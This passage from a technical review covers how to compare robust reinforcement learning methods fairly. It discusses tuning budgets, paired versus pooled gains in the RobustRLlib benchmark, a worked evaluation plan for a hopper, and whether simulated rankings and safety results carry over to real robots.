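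The stopping point can also favour one method. In RRLS, TD3 and domain randomization learned quickly on the walker, while RARL stabilized only towards the end of its 5 million steps. A comparison at 1 million steps would have made RARL look worse. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* cites earlier evidence that algorithm rankings can change with training length. Testing saved policies from several points in training under a few perturbed conditions would show whether the ranking had stopped changing.

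### How tuning changes a ranking

Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of an adversary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tuning them as part of the method. If researchers search widely for good settings for one algorithm but use only the defaults for another, the comparison reflects the difference in tuning as much as the difference between the algorithms.

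A budget curve makes this visible. It gives the score to expect from the best of n randomly drawn configurations. With M configurations tested and their scores sorted from x₁ (lowest) to x_M (highest),

expected best of n = sum over i of x_i · [ (i/M)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/M)ⁿ ]

Suppose method A returns 1,000 with three of its four configurations and 3,000 with the fourth, while method B returns 1,800 with all four. With one random draw of a configuration, A's expected return is 1,500, which is below B's. With two draws, A's expected best return is 1,875, which is above B's, and with ten it is about 2,890. A researcher with time for one attempt should therefore prefer B, while a company that can run a large search should prefer A.

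Recent large experiments suggest that a hyperparameter search can find a good policy long before it produces a reliable ranking of algorithms. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) used 200 trials for each pair of algorithm and dataset in its full search. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but agreement with the algorithm ranking from all 200 trials improved more slowly. Across the whole search, hyperparameters also caused more variation than the random seed, so a paper's ranking can depend on its settings even if it uses many seeds.

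Rankings are sometimes stable across search budgets. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) reports that its variant SAC-λ-R led at every budget on continuous tasks. On discrete tasks, several variants almost completely overlapped, and a different algorithm, PQN, gained most from extra configurations. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures how much tuning its method, BGP, needs. On one maze task, BGP reached 80 percent success after 35 evaluations and 84 percent after 200. A single arbitrary configuration already beat carefully tuned baselines, which is the most convincing kind of result because no plausible difference in tuning effort could explain it.

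These experiments concern ordinary scores. Robust methods are harder to compare because most also have a setting that controls how pessimistic they are. Its best value depends on the test, and its units differ between methods. RARL limits a force in newtons, ATLA a distance between normalized observations, and RFQI a distance between probability distributions. These limits cannot meaningfully be set to the same value, so an evaluator can only give each method an equal opportunity for tuning.

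Herremans and colleagues varied the uncertainty radius on a hopper with altered torso mass. A larger radius made the policy more robust up to a point. Performance was good from 0.045 to 0.075 but had declined at 0.12. Their main test included the same perturbation, so choosing the radius from these results would mean tuning on the test conditions.

Tuning only on nominal return creates the opposite problem. Pessimism often lowers return in the nominal environment, so the search may reduce the pessimism or turn it off. One example in RobustRLlib is RAMBO, an offline method that adversarially alters a learned model of the environment. Its adversary weight is 0.0003 on most tasks but zero on the two-legged walker, so adversarial training did not contribute to its scores there.

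The simplest solution is a third set of perturbations, used only for tuning. Tuning and evaluation also need separate random seeds. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tunes with seeds 100 to 109 and evaluates its standard runs with seeds 1 to 10. Seed 0 appears in both the pilot runs and the longer evaluation runs, but the pilot results are not included in the evaluation.

### Checkpoints, code and simulator versions

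RFQI is the only method in RobustRLlib that selects its own best checkpoint. Its worst-case learning targets work the same way whichever checkpoint the evaluator later picks, although Chen and colleagues argue that the rule shared by the other methods would break its mechanism. The other offline methods could also use a best-checkpoint rule. Picking the best of several saved policies protects against late collapses in training, which are common with adversaries, but also rewards lucky evaluations. If every method uses the same rule and the final test uses new episodes, neither effect favours any one method.

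Two programs that implement the same algorithm can perform very differently. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) tested five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three reached superhuman performance in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15 percent. A robust method could therefore beat a PPO baseline by a wide margin just because it builds on a better implementation of PPO than the baseline uses.

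RRLS has a milder form of this problem. Zouitine and colleagues took TD3 from the CleanRL library and M2TD3 from its original implementation. Both use the same learning rate and network size, but TD3 learns from 256 stored transitions per update and M2TD3 from 100. It isn't clear which method this favours. Running domain randomization inside the M2TD3 code, with random draws replacing the search for bad parameters, would remove the difference.

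RobustRLlib's settings also differ between some robust methods and their base algorithms. On the Fetch robot arm, DR-SAC uses a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.95, while plain SAC uses 0.0003 and 0.99. Any gain over SAC on that task could therefore come from the learning rate or discount factor as well as from the randomized physics.

Scores from different simulators or environment versions should not appear in the same table. Herremans and colleagues use version 4 of the hopper, Chen and colleagues use version 5, and Kim and Sreenath run their walker in the Brax physics engine rather than MuJoCo. Chen and colleagues also normalize their version 5 locomotion scores with reference returns from version 2 of D4RL, an older collection of offline datasets. This doesn't change the ranking within each task, but it affects how much each task counts in an average.

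### RobustRLlib's main comparison

The largest comparison so far covers 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 robust, over the 220 configurations of RobustRLlib's main grid. Each algorithm is tested on only half of the grid, with the eight online algorithms on one half and the 12 offline algorithms on the other. With five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition, the perturbed tests come to 220,000 episodes.

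The robust group led on average at every level of severity, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the harshest.

Chen and colleagues calculate two gains for each family of methods to find out where the lead comes from. The paired gain compares each robust method with its own base algorithm under the same conditions. The pooled gain compares the family's average with the average of all six standard methods. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

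| Family | Paired gain | Methods paired | Pooled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning rule or inputs (ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC) | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 3 of 3 | 9.5 [7.2, 11.8] |
| Online, altered environment (two versions of RARL, DR-SAC) | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | 2 of 3 | 9.6 [7.3, 11.8] |
| Offline, altered learning rule (RFQI, RORL, ATLA) | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 1 of 3 | 2.9 [1.3, 4.4] |
| Offline, altered data (RSC, RAMBO) | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 1 of 2 | 7.6 [4.2, 11.1] |
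| Offline, generated futures (ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL) | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | 3 of 3 | 9.8 [7.9, 11.7] |

The methods in the last row of the table learn a model that generates possible future states and train on its output. They have the largest pooled gain, 9.8 points, but gain only 2.5 points over their own base algorithm, and the interval for that gain includes zero. All three build on IQL. The difference between the two gains means that plain IQL, with no robustness mechanism, scores about 7.3 points above the standard average, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of these methods' apparent advantage.

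Weighting each family by its number of methods gives the robust methods a group lead of about 7.9 points. About 2.6 of those points come from IQL's head start, since five of the 14 robust methods build on IQL.

Pooled gains also depend on which tasks each family of methods was tested on. Of the six standard methods, two are online and four are offline, and half of the tasks differ between the two settings. A family can therefore have a high pooled gain partly because its tasks were easier.

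Paired gains are better evidence, but they leave out methods without a matching baseline. In the family of RFQI, RORL and offline ATLA, only ATLA has one. ATLA scores 3.8 points above its baseline, IQL, and IQL's own lead over the standard average puts ATLA about 11 points above that average. The family as a whole is only 2.9 points above it, so RFQI and RORL together must average about one point below. The paired gain therefore describes the family's best case.

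Pairing does not remove every other difference either. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained two and a half times as long as the PPO they are paired with, and ATLA-SA also has memory. Either difference could account for some of their family's 5.5 points. The intervals cover chance differences between training runs but not these systematic ones.

### Stated targets and measured strengths

Chen and colleagues also conclude that the kind of change a method is meant to handle does not reliably predict where it does well. The main grid gives this some support. Almost all of its configurations change the physics, yet the online methods designed for corrupted observations or misleading correlations gained 5.5 points over their base algorithms, nearly as much as the 6.6 points for those trained in altered environments. ATLA's extra training may explain some of that similarity.

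In the hopper tests with one source of disruption at a time, DR-SAC performed best under changed dynamics and under delayed sensing and action, although its training did not include delays. ATLA-SA-PPO performed best under corrupted observations, its stated target, and under disturbed actions. Among the offline methods, the best one depended on the source of disruption.

So the labels are somewhat informative. Both online leaders came first on the disruption they were designed for, and in the main grid the methods that model or randomize the dynamics were the strongest under controlled physical changes. But the labels do not predict the methods' additional strengths, and several other methods labeled "dynamics" did not lead on dynamics. These results come almost entirely from one robot, and Chen and colleagues caution that the ranking depends on the task and the specific perturbation.

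Two of the five observation tests search for the most misleading input, using a method described as requiring a policy without memory. ATLA-SA-PPO has memory, so an evaluator should check in the code how these two attacks were applied to it before relying on its lead in the observation tests.

### Native or matched settings

Chen and colleagues use native settings for the main comparison, meaning each method keeps the training procedure and budget its authors prescribed. This prevents a careless reimplementation from hurting a method's results. A shared configuration chosen for PPO could put a robust method at a disadvantage, because its adversary may need a lower learning rate than the base algorithm or more steps before training settles. Native settings also give results that are relevant to someone who wants to download a method and use it.

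Comparing methods at their published settings is a poor way to find out why a method works. If ATLA beats PPO after more training, the user still gets a better policy, but the researcher learns little about whether the adversary helped. Published settings also reflect how much effort each team spent on tuning, often for older tasks and different perturbations.

Matched settings keep everything except the method the same. RRLS comes close to this by using a shared base algorithm, network architecture and number of steps. Chen and colleagues use a matched design for their simulated humanoid and drawer tasks, where all five methods build on PPO and have the same number of main training interactions. However, the same settings can suit some methods better than others. If every method must use the learning rate that works best for TD3, TD3 has an advantage that is hard to see in a table of identical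 hyperparameters.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving algorithms a comparable opportunity to perform well, rather than the same hyperparameters. An evaluator can match simulator access, network size, memory and total training budget, then tune the settings whose best values differ between methods. This is the better default for testing a claim about a robustness mechanism. A study can also report results under each method's original settings in a separate table, to check whether the new implementation reproduces the published performance.

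### A worked comparison plan

Suppose a researcher has built a new adversarial method on TD3 and wants to know whether it makes a hopper more robust than domain randomization does. The method trains in simulators with altered torso mass and friction.

1. **Separate the tracks.** The new method, domain randomization and M2TD3 compete in one track because all three may alter the physics during training. Plain TD3 is a reference from the nominal-only track. Offline methods would need a third track, with the same recordings for everyone.

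2. **Divide the perturbations before training.** One possible split, in multiples of nominal, is:

| Purpose | Torso mass | Friction | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.8 to 1.25 | None |
| Tuning | 0.7 and 1.4 | 0.7 | None |
| Test with familiar factors | 0.5, 0.6, 1.7 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.6 | None |
| Test with new factors | 1 | 1 | Leg length at 0.8 and 1.25; a delay of one control step |

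Motor strength would be a weaker choice for the last row, because it overlaps with mass. The researcher should also test inside the training range and report those results separately.

3. **Match what is not part of the mechanism.** All methods use the same TD3 code, network size, policy inputs and simulator version. Each gets 3 million steps, including any extra transitions that it simulates to compute its learning targets. The researcher also records computing time.

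4. **Tune every method equally, including the baselines.** Each gets 30 random configurations with one training seed. The best five then get three more seeds each, for a total of 45 runs per method. The search includes the adversary's strength for the new method and the width of the randomization range, up to the limits in the table, for domain randomization. A baseline with an arbitrary range is too easy to beat. Thirty configurations may be too few for a stable ranking, so the researcher publishes the budget curves as well.

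5. **Train again with new seeds.** Each method gets ten runs with its chosen configuration, and the final checkpoint goes into the test.

6. **Switch off the mechanism.** The researcher trains ten more policies with the new method's code, replacing the adversary's choices with uniform random draws over the baseline's tuned range and using the baseline's other settings. This should reproduce the domain-randomization score. If it doesn't, the two implementations differ in some way that the researcher has missed.

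7. **Calculate paired gains in the nominal and perturbed environments.** The comparison with TD3 shows what the whole approach adds, and the comparison with domain randomization shows what the adversary adds to varied training.

For four methods, this takes 180 tuning runs, 40 final runs and 10 runs with the adversary off. At 3 million steps each, the total is 690 million steps, nearly three times what RRLS used to train five methods on one robot. Tuning accounts for nearly four-fifths of the runs, so a researcher without enough compute should try fewer configurations for every method rather than tune only the new one.

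Imagine that the final policies have these mean returns:

| Method | Nominal | Perturbed | Gain over TD3, nominal | Gain over TD3, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 3,000 | 1,400 | – | – |
| Domain randomization | 2,900 | 2,200 | −100 | 800 |
| New method | 3,300 | 2,400 | 300 | 1,000 |

The new method has the highest return in both columns, so it is the best choice for someone who needs a policy. But its lead over domain randomization shrinks from 400 in the nominal environment to 200 under perturbation. If intervals over the training seeds confirm those differences, the new method is a better way to train a hopper, but the researcher has no evidence that its adversary makes the hopper less sensitive to changed physics than random variation does.

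## Checking whether scores carry over to real robots

Someone choosing a policy for a real robot wants to know whether the policy that did best under simulated changes will also do best on the robot, and whether it will break anything. A high score in a parameter sweep is stronger evidence that a policy tolerates certain changes to the simulator than that it will work on hardware, because a real robot differs from the simulator in more than its masses and frictions.

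### What a parameter sweep leaves unchanged

A simulator computes each next state as

s′ = f(s, a; ξ)

where ξ contains the masses, frictions and other parameters. A sweep changes ξ and keeps the equations f. On a real robot, f is different too. Gears have play, motors weaken as they heat up, and a foot on carpet doesn't obey a single friction coefficient. With a delay, the next state also depends on commands from several steps ago, and no choice of mass or friction can reproduce that.

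Contact is a particularly awkward case because simulator errors can be counted as policy failures. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which robot arms put objects into containers. The physics engine, PhysX, sometimes registered an overlap of about two centimetres between a can and the wall of its basket when the two weren't touching. It then removed the false overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which threw the can out of the basket, and the benchmark usually counted a failure. In a test without a robot, the engine threw the can out from 91 percent of 300 resting positions. Making the can ten times heavier lowered this only to 90 percent, so varying the mass would not have removed the error.

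The error also affected the ranking of policies. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For five models with 30 real trials each, the correlation between simulated and real rankings was 0.40 in the original engine and 0.97 in a repaired one. With five models, 0.97 means the same order apart from a tie. On another PhysX benchmark, however, correcting for such errors did not change the order of the eight models tested, and in MuJoCo they appeared in only 7 of 700 episodes.

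Robust methods can also perform similarly when a simulator's parameters change but differently when its equations change. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compares the method of the same name with RAMU, which protects against uncertain predictions of the next state. The two performed comparably on tasks from the Real-World RL suite. On a race-car task, where the training simulator left out phenomena present in the test simulator, SPiDR did much better and was the only method to meet the safety constraint.

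SPiDR runs several randomized simulators from the same state and action, and treats disagreement between their predictions as an extra safety penalty. But if all the simulators make the same mistake, their predictions match and the penalty is zero.

### Ranges borrowed from working robots

Basing the ranges on hardware can keep the parameter values realistic, though it doesn't correct the equations. The best basis is a measurement, such as the delay that Chen and colleagues recorded on their two-armed robot. For RobustRLlib's combined tests, they instead took ranges from OmniH2O and from the 2018 domain-randomization paper by Peng and colleagues.

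Both projects used their ranges to train policies in simulation for real robots. If a policy trained over these ranges works on the robot, the ranges were probably wide enough, but the robot's true friction could still lie outside them.

The hopper's ranges don't quite match their source either. RobustRLlib also uses OmniH2O's ranges for its Unitree G1 humanoid, which allows a comparison:

| Quantity | G1 reference range | Hopper test range |
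|---|---|---|
| Mass, multiple of normal | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Friction (coefficient for the G1, multiple for the hopper) | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.38 to 1.06 |
| Motor gains or strength, multiple of normal | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.84 to 1.14 |
| Torque noise | 10 percent | 6 percent |

Each limit for mass, friction and motors in the last column is the G1 limit raised to the power 0.6, and the noise is 0.6 times as large. The Pusher's ranges appear to have been widened rather than narrowed. Peng and colleagues varied the arm's masses from 0.25 to 4 times normal, and raising those limits to the power 2.5 gives RobustRLlib's 0.03 to 32.

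The values look deliberately rescaled, although Chen and colleagues describe them as the reference systems' own settings. The hopper test is milder than its source, and the Pusher test is far harsher. An evaluator who rescales a borrowed range should publish the original limits and the scaling factor, because the original project's success on hardware is not evidence for the new range.

### High scores with strained joints and falls

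RobustRLlib's drawer and humanoid tasks, both run in Isaac Lab, show why an evaluator should record safety separately from return. Chen and colleagues tested plain PPO and four robust methods built on it: DR-PPO (domain randomization), ATLA-PPO, RAMU-PPO and SPiDR-PPO. Each training run took about 150 million steps.

In the drawer task, a Franka robot arm must pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. Each test condition changes one quantity: the friction of the robot or the handle, the cabinet's mass, one of two arm controller settings, the drawer's damping, or the delay, which rises to 50 or 67 milliseconds. An episode counts as safe if the total penalty for straining the joints near their limits stays below 20.

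DR-PPO opened the drawer about as often as SPiDR-PPO but never stayed within this budget. This is partly because SPiDR-PPO was trained with the joint cost and the same budget of 20, while DR-PPO was trained only for reward. The result doesn't rule out safe behaviour from domain randomization, but it shows that a policy can succeed in nearly every episode while straining the joints too much in all of them.

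On the G1, Chen and colleagues measured return over five conditions beyond the reference range: lower friction, heavier parts, a shifted centre of mass, noisier motors and a longer delay. They measured safety as the share of episodes in which the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds with its commands delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest return kept the robot upright in about a quarter of these episodes. Only one of the five return conditions involves a delay, so a policy can let the robot fall whenever commands arrive late and still have a high average return.

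In the appendix, SPiDR-PPO had the highest return and survival under delay. This is hard to reconcile with the main result unless the appendix measures return under those delays. Either way, a results table should give delay on the G1 its own column.

Chen and colleagues report no hardware tests of these methods, but As and colleagues tested domain randomization and SPiDR on two robots, running each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a four-legged Unitree Go1. This comparison is fairer than the drawer task because both methods used a safety constraint during training. Domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both robots, while SPiDR met it on both.

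On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved to hardware, so comparing their rewards would not have revealed the safety problem. RAMU followed its commands in only 12 percent of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, but it used its default settings, and tuning might have helped.

### Do simulated rankings hold on hardware?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to rank several robust methods under simulated changes in physics and then check that ranking on a real robot. A study by As and colleagues tested robust methods on hardware but did not calculate a rank correlation.

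The closest evidence comes from *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025), which tested walking policies for the Unitree G1 in MuJoCo and on the real robot. All the policies were checkpoints from two training runs of one method, so they probably differed less than policies from different methods would.

The rank correlation between simulation and hardware was below 0.25 for 13 policies stepping in place on undisturbed ground. Training an adversary against each policy to push on the robot's joints and body gave a slightly worse prediction of the hardware ranking. The reward during training was the worst predictor of the three, with a negative correlation.

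For a harder test, Khor and Weng had five policies walk over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulation replaced these objects with forces of up to 20 newtons on the ankles and feet. With a reward that covered posture, joint movement and stability, the simulated and real rankings matched exactly. A random ordering of five policies has a 1 in 120 chance of doing so, so the match is reasonable evidence of agreement under that reward. With a reward for stability alone, the correlation was −0.3, which could easily be chance.

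Khor and Weng also tried a pessimistic simulated score, which gives extra weight to states with low reward. At its best settings, this raised the correlation to 0.55 on undisturbed ground and from −0.3 to 0.9 on the rough ground. But they found those settings by comparing the results with the hardware ranking, which someone choosing a policy before hardware tests would not have. Their proof that pessimism never worsens the ranking assumes that pessimism always reduces the variance of the reward. That is false for a robot that earns 1 in nine states out of ten and 0 in the tenth, because extra weight on the bad state increases the variance.

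*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics competition in which four learned controllers had to swing up a double pendulum and balance it. The simulated robustness score covered wrong model parameters, noise, sluggish motors, delay and random disturbances. In one of the two events, a controller called MC-PILCO scored 0.24 in simulation, while the other three scored 0.69 to 0.75. On the real pendulum, MC-PILCO proved very robust to unexpected disturbances, but before that test its team had trained it on data from the real pendulum. The two results therefore describe different policies, so the contrast between them isn't clear evidence that the simulation failed to predict real robustness.

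Other studies compare object-handling policies in simulation and on real robots under matched conditions, without altering the physics. *F4R* (2026) tested 24 policies over eight tasks, with 20 real and 100 simulated trials each, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.76 between real and simulated success rates. The policies had trained on 10, 30 or 50 demonstrations, and differences that large are easier to detect than a small gap between two robust methods. Individual simulated success rates could still be far from the real ones. One policy hung up a cup in 80 percent of real trials but 20 percent of simulated ones.

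In *DREAM* (2026), success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than on real robots, but the comparison between policies gave the same result. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) found the same winner in simulation and reality in eight of nine comparisons between two policies. In the ninth, the policies succeeded 40 and 35 percent of the time in reality, and 37.5 and 73.75 percent in simulation. The real gap is small enough to be chance, but the simulation clearly overestimated the second policy's success rate.

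These results are encouraging for simulators that closely match a particular scene, but they are weak evidence that a ranking under a simulated 50 percent increase in mass would hold for a real robot carrying a load.

### Running the check

An evaluator with a four-legged robot could run the missing study on a modest scale:

1. **Freeze at least ten policies.** They should come from several methods and training runs, including a plain baseline and domain randomization.
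2. **Set up the real conditions first.** Three are enough to start with: normal, a 4-kilogram payload, and a smooth floor. Weigh the payload, note its position, measure the floor's friction, log the command delay, and enter these values in the simulator before seeing any hardware results.
3. **Use the same task in both places.** The starting pose, commands, time limit and success rule should match. The reward should use only quantities that the robot can measure. Khor and Weng dropped the terms for the position and speed of the pelvis for this reason.
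4. **Shuffle the hardware trials.** Otherwise a weak battery or worn foot counts against whichever policy goes last. Twenty trials per policy and condition make 600 in total.
5. **Record failures separately from return.** List falls, emergency stops and joint-limit violations, and decide beforehand how to score an episode in which the operator catches the robot.
6. **Calculate the rank correlation within each condition.**

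For n policies without ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a policy's simulated and real ranks. A correlation of 0.8 has a rough 95 percent interval of −0.3 to 0.99 with five policies, 0.3 to 0.95 with ten, and 0.5 to 0.9 with twenty. If the question is which method to use rather than which policy, n is the number of methods.

*H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods per task, too few for a stable correlation, so it pooled 16 method-task pairs. Pooling can hide consistent mistakes in how a simulator ranks policies. Suppose that on a real robot, policy A succeeds 90 percent of the time on an easy floor and 40 percent on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 80 and 30 percent of the time. If the simulator gives 80 and 30 percent for A and 90 and 40 percent for B, it wrongly ranks B above A on both floors, yet the pooled Pearson correlation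 is 0.92.

The size of the ranking mistakes matters too, and H2RBench and DREAM both measure it with the mean maximum rank violation. One way to calculate it is to take, for each policy, the largest real performance gap between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and then average these gaps. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 90 and 30 percent therefore adds much more than swapping two at 40 and 35 percent.

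Noise in the hardware trials limits all these measures. In one comparison in *AnyRank* (2026), 50 real trials per policy were too few to separate two policies statistically. For two policies that each succeed about half the time, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points with 50 trials each and 31 points with 20 trials each. The evaluator can split each policy's hardware trials in half, rank the policies on each half, and correlate the two rankings. If the correlation is low, the hardware ranking is too uncertain to judge the simulator by.

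Paired results can also reduce the number of hardware trials needed later. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones, and reports average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 between paired scores in two settings. In standard estimators of this kind, a correlation of ρ reduces the variance by at most a fraction ρ², which is about half in the first setting and a third in the second. These correlations are for individual test situations, so they don't show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly.

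The evaluator should also check whether simulating the perturbation improves the prediction, by correlating the real ranking under the payload with two simulated rankings, one with the payload and one without. In Khor and Weng's rough-ground test with the stability reward, the simulated rankings with and without pushes both had a correlation of −0.3 with the real ranking, so adding pushes did not improve the prediction.
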